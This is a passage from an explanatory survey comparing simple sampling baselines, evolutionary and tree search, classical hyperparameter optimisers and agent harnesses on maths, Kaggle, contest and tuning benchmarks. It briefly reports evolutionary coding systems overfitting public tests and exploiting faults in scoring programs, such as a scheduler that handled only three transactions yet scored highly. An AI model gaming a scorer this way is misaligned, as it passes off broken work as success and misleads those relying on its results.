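AIRA2 scored higher when its agents built on earlier solutions than when they repeatedly started from scratch. This suggests that some form of revision helps, but a search may not need trees, archives of diverse programs or special rules for choosing which programs to build on. Those features take work to build and usually make each prompt longer, so several researchers have compared them with much simpler methods.

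### Two simple baselines

Independent sampling sends the underlying LLM the same prompt many times, runs every program it returns and keeps the one with the best score. The attempts don't affect each other, so they can run in parallel.

Sequential conditioned sampling starts with a batch of independent programs. It then randomly picks a few of the programs that ran, with poor programs as likely to be chosen as good ones. It adds these programs and their scores to the prompt and requests another batch. After several batches, it can start over from scratch.

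Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) proposed both methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* to test systems that evolve programs with a language model. Each method fits in one Python file. For mathematical problems, the sequential version generated 20 programs per batch and included three earlier ones in each prompt. Six trials of ten batches produced 1,200 programs in all.

In theory, a step-by-step search should need far fewer programs than independent sampling when a solution requires several unlikely ideas. Suppose a good nuclei pipeline needs three improvements, each of which appears in one program out of 50 and lowers the error by itself. If they occur independently, all three will appear together in one program out of 125,000. A search that keeps each improvement it finds, in any order, needs about 91 programs on average to collect all three. Independent sampling is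 therefore competitive only if the backbone can fairly often write the whole solution at once.

### Mathematics, Kaggle and programming contests

Gideoni and colleagues tested each method on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20, using only Gemini 2.5 models. The elaborate method was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system with tens of settings. The problems came from earlier work on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's closed-source system. In circle packing, for example, a program must fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii.

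| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve, for reference | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
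| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied it on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied it on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling is therefore about as good as ShinkaEvolve here, but independent sampling looks somewhat worse.

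The sample is also small. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each. Similar scores can also mean that all the methods did poorly. On the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, all three fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

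The Kaggle test used ten competitions from MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one GPU for each method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, the greedy tree-search agent, on six of them, and each won five medals. Independent sampling beat AIDE on only two and won three medals. Some differences are tiny, such as accuracies of 0.9623 and 0.9620, and a six-to-four split could easily be chance. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step to both sampling baselines that debugged each program until it worked.

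The baselines did best on ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where a perfect answer would take too long to compute, so the aim is to find a good one. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest two reasons. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, which may be inefficient with only 50 attempts. It also works strictly in sequence, so a poor early choice can affect everything that follows.

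However, these scores come from the contests' public tests, which can be misleading. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) rescored programs that four evolutionary systems had written for the same set of problems, using private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

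### The search space and the prompt

On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods stopped at 0.3521, barely better than the earlier human result of 0.3523. The original formulation only allowed functions built from four polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to make the arithmetic more stable. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve then reached 0.3482. For all three methods, the new formulation improved the result about twenty times as much as the original search had.

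Narrowing the search space has the opposite effect. When the circles could have a radius of at most 0.1, all three methods found the same packing score of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. In each of these cases, the search space limited the best possible score, and simple methods could also reach that limit. By contrast, every method stopped well below a known solution on the kissing problem, so a better search could still have helped.

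A prompt can also make one method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests placing larger circles near the centre and names a suitable optimisation package. With these hints, it reached its developers' published result in all three runs, compared with one of three runs with a plain prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split this favourable to the hints one time in five. ShinkaEvolve's narrow win on circle packing in the table came from a single run with a plain prompt, so it might not happen again.

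The same hints lowered both baselines' scores, to 2.626 for independent sampling and 2.621 for sequential. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their system tended to make. In an earlier experiment, a different prompt, which included an exact function for calculating the largest possible radii, let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt, but a prompt tuned for one system can still put the others at a disadvantage.

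### How a noisy score selected poor scaffolds

In another test, the methods searched for scaffolds, programs that make several calls to a language model and combine the results into one answer. The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with up to ten calls per question to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. Independent sampling evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and another evolutionary system, ADAS, up to 90. Each method chose its scaffold using the 30 questions from 2024, asked three times each, and that scaffold was then tested on the 2025 questions.

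Every search method's accuracy fell by more than 10 points between validation and test. All of them did worse on the test than majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting's accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would account for the 5 points that majority voting lost. Luck can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 evaluations of each question to reduce the standard deviation of a typical scaffold's score to 0.5 points. With three evaluations, this would be about $0.5 \times \sqrt{60/3} \approx 2.2$ points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about 5 points better than it is.

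When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times, those from ShinkaEvolve beat those from independent sampling in 49% of comparisons. Changing the search method helped less than evaluating in two stages, with a quick test of every scaffold and then a more thorough test of the best ones. Independent sampling with this two-stage evaluation, and a selection rule that compared whole distributions of scores instead of averages, found a scaffold about as good as majority voting over ten answers. That is an improvement, but a person could have written the majority vote in a few lines of code.

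### Greedy search compared with tree search

*FML-bench* compares the search strategies of six agents by giving them the same backbone model (GPT-5.4), code editor, and system for running experiments. Each agent tried to improve an existing method on 18 machine learning research tasks, in three rounds of 100 experiments. The score is the improvement as a fraction of the metric's full range, with no penalty for ending below the starting point. For three tasks, the metric has no natural worst value, so the range runs from the starting score to a perfect one.

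The AI Scientist v2, which runs a four-stage tree search and keeps a journal of its experiments, scored 0.193, and Karpathy's greedy autoresearch loop scored 0.192. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the three rounds, each average has a standard error of about 0.01 from run-to-run variation alone, which makes even AIDE's 0.178 hard to distinguish from these two scores. The UCT agent that Toledo and colleagues built before AIRA2 scored 0.132 and was clearly behind on these tasks, although all the agents ran without their original editors and some other parts.

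The *FML-bench* team suggests that the best strategy depends on how often an edit improves the score. If improvements are dense, a greedy agent can climb steadily. If they are sparse, it may get stuck, while an agent that keeps several lines of work open has more chances to find a way forward. To measure density, the team divided the total improvement of all the successful steps by how far those steps had moved from the original code. It then split the tasks at the median. The averages for the two halves, calculated from the published results for each task, are:

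| Agent | Search strategy | All tasks | Dense half | Sparse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | staged tree search | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | greedy | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | mostly greedy tree | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | evolution | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | separate lines of work | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
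| AIRA | UCT tree search | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Autoresearch falls from first place on the dense tasks to sixth on the sparse ones, as the theory predicts. But the split is partly circular because the team measured density from the agents' own gains, so a task on which Autoresearch did well was more likely to count as dense. Nearly all of The AI Scientist v2's lead over Autoresearch on the sparse tasks comes from two of the nine, and on one of those its score varied widely between rounds (0.245 ± 0.182).

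The team built AdaptiveSearch to test the idea. It searches greedily until 50 steps have brought almost no progress, then develops up to three of its best solutions in turn, making a different kind of change to each. Its overall lead of 0.015 is small compared with the variation between runs. It also had an advantage over the other agents, because one of its rules used a constant for each task that was derived from their 324 runs on the same tasks. A better test would classify new tasks before any competing agent ran on them. It would also include an agent that switches strategy at a fixed step, to show whether detecting the lack of progress matters.

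The 324 runs give some evidence against pursuing variety for its own sake, because the number of distinct kinds of solution in a run had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01).

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, changed the rule for accepting a revision. Simulated annealing, a classical method, always accepts an improvement and accepts a loss with probability

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{M' - M}{T}\right)$$

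where $M$ is the old score, $M'$ the new one and $T$ a temperature that falls over time. In a task to write rules for diagnosing breast cancer, the starting temperature gave an 85% chance of accepting a change that misclassified one more of the 114 validation patients. The greedy agent averaged 95.9% test accuracy and annealing 94.1%, with half as many rounds for the greedy agent. On a second task, tuning a model that predicts income, the two rules and a version with three parallel agents were almost identical, but the greedy agent used less than half as many evaluations.

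Li's explanation is that the backbone already proposes sensible changes, so most of the gain comes in the first round and there are few local optima to escape. That is plausible for these familiar problems. But the difference on the cancer task is about two test patients, with three runs per rule, and Li tested annealing on only two of the paper's four tasks. This evidence makes a greedy agent a good first choice, but it doesn't show that the agent will cope with a task where results have to get worse before they improve.

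### Where elaborate search has done better

ML-Master, the UCT tree-search agent that Liu and colleagues developed, did much better than AIDE on all 75 MLE-bench competitions when both used DeepSeek-R1:

| Task complexity | ML-Master, medal rate | AIDE, medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.5% | 27.3% |
| Medium | 20.2% | 7.9% |
| High | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| All | 29.3% | 14.7% |

The ML-Master results average three runs, while AIDE's come from only one, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. ML-Master also submitted valid predictions more often, in 93.3% of runs compared with 78.6% for AIDE. If AIDE had matched that rate and won medals with the same share of its valid submissions, its medal rate would still have been only about 17%, so most of the lead comes from better solutions.

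It is less clear that the UCT rule produced these results. ML-Master also runs three workers in parallel and adds lessons from the parent script and its siblings to the backbone's reasoning. Liu and colleagues had not yet tested these features separately when they published. Toledo and colleagues had found that changing the search policy around AIDE's operators made little difference, which suggests that the added lessons or the parallel workers could matter more.

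Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, isolated one addition to the rule. Their system searches for workflows that answer questions by finding and ranking documents. It saves intermediate results, so a new workflow costs less if it shares its first steps with an old one. The search therefore subtracts the predicted cost $\hat{b}_v$ of the remaining work:

$$\frac{Q_v}{N_v} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N_v}} - \gamma\hat{b}_v$$

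where $\gamma$ sets how much cost counts. With equal token budgets and five runs each, the search methods chose workflows with these scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents:

| Search method | Test F1 (overlap with the correct answers) |
|---|---|
| Agent-UCT | 69.57 ± 0.28 |
| Random choice of branch | 68.80 ± 0.87 |
| Plain UCT | 68.01 ± 1.12 |
| Independent sampling of workflows | 67.18 ± 1.59 |

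Agent-UCT beat independent sampling by 2.4 points, so taking cost into account seems worthwhile when workflows can share steps that have already been run. The experiment provides less support for tree search in general, since choosing branches at random did at least as well as plain UCT. The budget allowed only about 18 full evaluations per search, and every adaptive choice the researchers recorded for the tree methods concerned a workflow's first step. The researchers had also seen results on the test questions during development. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Agent-UCT led the evolutionary system AFlow by 1.5 points at the smallest budget but had no lead at the largest.

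Evolutionary systems can also perform differently from one another. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared their system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, using the same backbone and budget. Their system found the best solution on six of nine mathematical problems. All three use evolution, so this result shows that design details matter, but not that any of the systems beats sampling.

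### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that researchers measure budgets differently. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt contains earlier programs, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. When both methods generate the same number of programs, evolution therefore uses about six times as many tokens.

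With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and lost slightly in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading out points so that no three form a small triangle. Equalizing tokens gave independent sampling more attempts, but it had almost stopped improving, so evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7%. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so a larger budget might have widened its lead.

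Checking the programs mattered more. On a task to schedule 300 database transactions, one evolutionary system seemed to score five times as high as sampling, but its best program had scheduled only three transactions. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the lead fell to 2%. Some of evolutionary search's apparent advantage in other studies may also come from exploiting faults in the scoring program, because a search that builds on its best result will keep using any exploit it finds.

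How much a search saves also depends on the backbone. In the nuclei example, each of three improvements appeared in one program out of 50. If a stronger backbone included each of them in one program out of five, independent sampling would need about 125 attempts to get all three together, and a step-by-step search would need about 9 steps. If each step used six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, the search would use as many tokens as just over 50 attempts, a saving of a little more than half. With the weaker backbone, the search would use the equivalent of about 550 attempts instead of 125,000, a saving of more than 99%.

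Real searches may also use few of the steps available to them. In the 100-iteration runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems. Such short paths leave less for a sophisticated search policy to contribute. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

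The Heilbronn problem seems to favor methods that build on earlier programs. Evolution had its largest lead on this problem in Oved and colleagues' comparison, and independent sampling had the lowest score on it in Gideoni and colleagues' test. But sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve on it in the latter test despite choosing earlier programs at random, so careful selection may not have been necessary.

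Parallel hardware and expensive experiments can also change the comparison. On the mathematical problems, the baselines finished in one to three hours because their programs could run in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. On Kaggle tasks, a single training run can take hours of GPU time, so a longer prompt adds relatively little to the cost, and thousands of independent attempts are impractical. This may be why independent sampling did worse against AIDE than against ShinkaEvolve, and why AIRA2 gained so much from revising its solutions over several days.

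## Agents compared with classical optimisers

The sampling baselines still used a language model to write every program. Classical optimisers adjust a fixed list of settings without a language model, and choosing the next trial takes almost no compute. They may be sufficient when the steps of a pipeline are already settled.

Most of the evidence comes from tuning hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training a model, such as the number of layers or the learning rate.

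### What each method remembers

Random search draws every setting from its allowed range without using the results of earlier trials. It is still a good baseline, because 60 trials have a 95% chance of landing at least once in the best 5% of the search space.

Tree-structured Parzen estimators (TPE) keep a record of every trial. After a few random trials, the method splits the record into a good group, say the best quarter, and the rest. It estimates how densely each group covers the space, which gives two functions, $\ell(x)$ for the good group and $g(x)$ for the others, and looks for settings with a high ratio

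$$\frac{\ell(x)}{g(x)}$$

Suppose TPE has run 40 trials on the nuclei images. Six of the ten best trials used a minimum area between 25 and 35 pixels, but only three of the other 30 did. The ratio of these proportions is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so TPE will probably sample that range again. A crash counts as a very bad score, which lowers the ratio near the settings that crashed.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a summary instead of a record. It draws candidates from a cloud of points,

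$$x = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

where $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ a covariance matrix that describes its shape. After each batch, CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves $m$ towards the best ones. If strong denoising only works with a small minimum area, the successful candidates lie along a slanted line, and $C$ stretches the cloud in that direction. The step size $\sigma$ grows when successive moves point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out. For 13 numeric settings, the summary consists of 13 numbers for $m$, one for $\sigma$ and 91 for $C$.

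Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process fits a smooth surface to all the earlier results. The fitted model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested point, and the optimiser uses both to pick a point that could improve the score.

A language model's only record of earlier trials is the text in its prompt. After 200 trials of 14 settings, that text contains 2,800 setting values and 200 scores, and the model has to infer from it each time which combinations crash. However, training gives the model useful information before the first trial, for example that GPUs handle batch sizes such as 64 or 128 well.

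Some models seem to rely on prior knowledge and ignore experimental results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had open models choose genetic and molecular experiments. Randomly shuffling the outcomes of past experiments did not make the agents perform worse.

### Nine methods on one training script

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods for tuning the small language model from Karpathy's autoresearch loop. They extracted 14 settings from its training script, including depth, batch size and several learning rates, and set the allowed ranges by hand. Each trial trained the model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs with different random seeds. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each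 byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from Karpathy's defaults, which score about 0.991.

The table lists some methods more than once, with different language models. The ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, and the last column is the share of trials that crashed because the GPU ran out of memory.

| Method | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
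| Centaur (hybrid), Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent that edits the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC, which predicts scores with a random forest | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent that edits the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
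| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

LLAMBO uses a language model inside Bayesian optimisation to suggest settings and predict their scores.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing the code narrows the gap to classical methods but doesn't close it, even with a frontier model. Their results don't show that a gap remains. TPE and Opus 4.6 are tied, because TPE's lead was only 0.0002 and the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.0002 would take about 2,100 runs of each method, at 24 hours a run.

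The classical methods did better inside the fixed space, where TPE beat the better LLAMBO version by 0.0094, or 3.6 standard errors. But these language-model methods ran on Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode switched off. Opus 4.6 only edited code or worked inside Centaur, so the study doesn't show how well it would tune the 14 settings alone.

Fewer memory failures did not always mean better results, which complicates Ferreira and colleagues' argument that avoiding them matters more than searching widely. SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and still beat CMA-ES on average, while the agent limited to the 14 settings almost never crashed and came last. That agent avoided crashes because it stayed in one small region, with steps about a seventh as long as TPE's.

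LLAMBO crashed about as often as random search, which Ferreira and colleagues take as a sign that its model couldn't keep track of past trials. That inference is fair for the original design. But the Optuna version hides failed trials from the part that predicts scores, so its 61% crash rate is weak evidence of how well the model can learn from them.

### Centaur

The hybrid Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. Each trial goes as follows:

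1. CMA-ES draws a candidate from its cloud.
2. In 70% of trials, the harness runs that candidate unchanged.
3. In the other 30%, the language model receives the candidate, the current $m$, $\sigma$ and $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It can accept the candidate or write its own.
4. CMA-ES updates its summary from the result, whoever proposed the settings.

The model nearly always wrote its own configuration instead of using the one proposed by CMA-ES, a classical optimiser. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The model changed these to 64 and short-range attention, which needs less memory, and also raised a learning rate. The result was the best so far in that run.

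Such examples make the hybrid look better than the overall counts do. In the same run, CMA-ES produced new best results at a slightly higher rate than the language model, with 18 in 187 trials compared with 6 in 88.

Ferreira and colleagues say that a model with 0.8 billion parameters is enough for Centaur to beat every classical method. But with that model, Centaur leads TPE by only 0.0002, which is well within noise. With Opus 4.6, it leads TPE by 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs each.

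It also isn't clear that the gains come from a large model's knowledge. When the 0.8B model handled 10% of trials, Centaur reached 0.9744 over two runs, close to the Opus result. When the 27B model handled 80%, the score worsened to 0.9902. Perhaps CMA-ES benefits from an occasional jump to a sensible point. The study doesn't report a version with random jumps, which would test this, or one that hid $m$, $\sigma$ and $C$ from the model, which would show whether sharing them matters.

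### Newer models and smaller budgets

Newer models have since replaced all the models in that study. The closest thing to a rerun is *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 on different problems, with ten seeds each. Centaur did worse than Ax, a standard Bayesian optimiser, on all 11 problems with a reported score. So its lead on one training script doesn't seem to carry over.

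Brunzema and colleagues' agent, Sara, uses a Gaussian-process optimiser as a tool. Sara can request suggestions from the optimiser, narrow the search ranges, check how reliable its predictions are, and overrule it. Sara's median result beat Ax's on 10 of 12 problems with Opus 4.8 and on all 12 with GPT-5.5. The largest gains came on simulated chemical reactions. On one, Ax's yield was 7.4 points below the best possible, while Sara's was 0.3 points below. However, Brunzema and colleagues wrote the formulas for these reactions, presumably from the same chemistry that the model was trained on. Without a description of the problem, Sara with Opus 4.8 roughly matched Ax.

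The researchers also tested the agent, Sara, without the optimiser, giving it only a command line. On standard test functions, Sara sometimes recognised the function from its results, even though the researchers had renamed the inputs and moved the optimum. On randomly generated functions with 12 or 16 inputs, which no model could have seen before, Sara clearly performed better with the optimiser.

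An LLM agent's good start can also come from a default configuration rather than from the model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM adviser on eight tabular datasets with five seeds each. The adviser's first configuration scored 88.7% in cross-validation, compared with 83.7% for random search and 86.7% for TPE. But that configuration was a fixed default that the harness ran before it called the model. When random search started from the same default, the adviser had lost its lead by the fifth trial and was 0.37 points behind by the twelfth.

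Nearly all the difference in test accuracy came from one dataset. On that dataset, the adviser, running on Claude Haiku, stayed near the default at 73%, while random search reached 82%. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, also reached 82%, so this failure may be disappearing.

In contrast, two benchmarks favour agents, but both give the optimiser very few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) took 30 machine learning projects from GitHub and allowed five trials on each after a baseline run. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the project's published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41, random search −0.03 and TPE −0.11.

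TPE usually begins with about ten random trials, so in this test it may never have started using earlier results to choose new settings. The benchmark also scores the last trial instead of the best one. This hurts any method still exploring at the end, while an agent can go back to its best settings for the last trial.

In *VEHBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing devices that harvest energy from vibration, CMA-ES did worse than most frontier agents with a limit of six queries. But its batch size was eight, so it ran out of queries before finishing its first batch. Both benchmarks show that prior knowledge is valuable when there are only five or six trials, but they don't show that agents search better than classical optimisers.

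### The dashcam study

The tests so far mostly involve tuning numbers. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses a search that also included larger design choices. In 27 days, two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They chose a pre-trained model to turn frames into features, a network to process those features over time, a loss function and the usual training settings. The discrete choices alone allow 108,000 combinations.

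Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in average precision across 838 runs. Architecture here means the pre-trained model together with the network on top of it, and average precision is a score that is 1 when every collision ranks above every harmless clip. The runs were spread very unevenly over 12 architectures, and with ten runs per architecture the figure falls to 50%. Most of the effect comes from the pre-trained model. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, the choice of network explained only 3.5% of the variance.

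The percentage also depends on what the agents tried, since including one very bad pre-trained model raises it. It shows that no amount of tuning would have made up for a poor choice of model here, but it isn't evidence that the agents were good at choosing, because random search and TPE can also pick from a list of pre-trained models.

A fresh random search trained 172 new configurations. After 50 trials, its best score was 0.965, while the agents' best was 0.985. That is a real advantage for the agents, but the trial count starts after the last of several bug fixes, when they already had a leaderboard built from thousands of earlier experiments.

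The random search also had some help, because the list it drew from included V-JEPA 2. The agents spent their first ten days on models trained on still images before they tried V-JEPA 2. If they added it to the list themselves, random search was given their best idea. If it was on the list from the beginning, random search would probably have tried it within a dozen trials.

The other two baselines, random choice and TPE, did slightly better than the agents, at about 0.987 after 50 trials. But they only picked from the 3,003 experiments that the agents had run after the bug fixes, so they didn't have to generate any configurations. The test also penalises agents that improve over time, because their best results come near the end and shuffling the same results moves some of them to the front.

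The study reports a best score of 0.9245, but in one of its comparisons the agents reach 0.985 within 50 runs, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. Li doesn't explain the difference. One figure may come from validation data and the other from test data, since the system recorded both, but 0.9245 appears in its table as a validation score. Until someone resolves this, 0.985 can only be used to compare methods within its own table. Even there, a gap of 0.02 could be due to a few clips, because the validation set has just 177.

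### ORFS-agent and chip design

*ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with a Bayesian tuner, OR-AutoTuner, for tuning software that turns a circuit description into a chip layout. The test used three circuits (a small processor, an encryption unit and a JPEG encoder) in two manufacturing technologies. The goal was to shorten the wiring, the clock period (which makes the chip faster), or both.

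With 12 settings, the agent had 600 runs of the design software and OR-AutoTuner had 1,000. These are the average changes relative to OR-AutoTuner, calculated from the published averages, with negative numbers better:

| Backbone | Wire length | Clock period | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +7.0% | +1.9% | +1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0% | −1.3% | −2.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.9% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

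The agent in this experiment could call a Gaussian-process optimiser, so the comparison was between a hybrid and an optimiser. A cleaner test used four settings, gave the agent no tools and allowed each side 375 runs. Sonnet 4.6 beat the optimiser on all six designs, by an average of 1.2% on wire length and 1.3% on clock period.

There is good reason to doubt the small wire-length gains in the main comparison. Sonnet 4.6 improved wire length by between 0.7% and 1.1% on each of the six designs, but in 20 repeat runs on one design with Sonnet 3.5, wire length varied by about 5%. Unless the newer model is far more consistent, gains measured from single runs should vary much more.

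In the repeat runs, Kimi K2.5's wire length is 0.981 times Sonnet 3.5's at every published rank from worst to second best. Independent runs would not produce this pattern.

In Ghose and colleagues' tables, all ten repeat runs with four settings have a worse clock period (1,275 to 1,309 picoseconds) than OR-AutoTuner has when it optimises both aims (1,264), although they also write that even the worst of the ten beat it. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents beat Bayesian optimisation at chip design, though the claim may still be true.

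### When to use which

A classical optimiser is the better choice when a short list of settings, starting from a sensible default, already contains a good solution and there is time for dozens of trials. A language model's knowledge then saves a few trials at most, and TPE or a Gaussian process makes better use of the results.

An agent is more useful than a classical optimiser when only a handful of trials can be run, or when the best change isn't among the options the optimiser was given, such as the new formulation of the uncertainty inequality that helped every search method. An agent can also adapt when requirements change. Halfway through a search, Brunzema and colleagues told Sara to map the trade-off between accuracy and computing cost instead of keeping cost under a limit. Sara rewrote the problem and kept all its earlier results.

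However, an agent needs a more capable model to search an open space. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the code-editing agent barely improved on the defaults with the 0.8B model and matched TPE only with Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, around nine in ten of its trials failed, mostly because the edited script crashed. Even with Opus, the freedom to change anything in the script brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because tuning the 14 settings could already achieve most of the improvement possible in five minutes of training.

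Many pipelines need both an agent and a classical optimiser. On the nuclei images, it takes an agent to notice the scale bar and crop it out. But once the agent has done that and chosen a segmentation model, it has little reason to guess the minimum area one value at a time. It can instead write ten lines of code that run 200 trials with TPE.

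## A single agent compared with hand-designed workflows and teams of agents

A single agent can do a whole job alone, for example cropping out a scale bar, picking a segmentation model and then calling an optimiser. Many harnesses instead fix the stages in advance or split the work among several agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. Developers designed much of this structure when a language model could only return text and an outside program had to run the code. Current models can run code and correct their own errors, so it is no longer obvious that the extra structure helps.

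### The case for a fixed workflow

A fixed workflow uses a fairly predictable number of tokens because a person has decided which model calls it makes. An agent may run for a long time, especially when it is failing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in 3,500 runs of the coding agent Qwen Code, solved tasks took 259,000 tokens on average and unsolved ones took 698,000.

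A workflow is also easier to check. If the nuclei pipeline always saves its outlines before and after it removes small objects, a technician can check the same two files every week. A weak model also has less to get wrong, since it fills in only one step at a time.

*Agentless* (2024) is a well-known workflow that repairs software in three phases: finding the faulty code, writing candidate repairs, and validating them. The model can't use tools or plan its own steps. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, *Agentless* had the best result of any open-source system at the time, and at low cost. *PatchPilot* (2025) describes how *Agentless* narrows its search from file to function to line, and points out that if every candidate repair fails validation, the workflow can't go back and look for the fault elsewhere.

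Model developers have still found the design useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, uses a version of *Agentless* with a simpler method for locating faults, so that training can focus on writing repairs.

mini-SWE-agent takes the opposite approach. This harness has only about a hundred lines of Python, and it gives the model a shell and a running history of the session. Its published scores are now well above those of *Agentless*, but they come from newer models, so they don't show which harness is better. A fair test needs the same model in both kinds of harness, and the most thorough one so far comes from machine learning engineering.

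### From a single reply to one long session

Brilliantov and colleagues built up a harness layer by layer while keeping the underlying model, hardware and time limit the same. Most of their runs used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 and one GPU on 29 MLE-bench tasks. Their 95% intervals account for variation between runs but treat the tasks as fixed, so they give little information about how the results would carry over to other tasks.

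The first layer, access to files and a shell, had the largest effect in the study. Even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, did better with it. Preview releases of DeepSeek V4 barely improved, but the final releases, which had more training as coding agents, clearly did. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that this training now provides much of what harnesses used to add, although the releases may differ in other ways.

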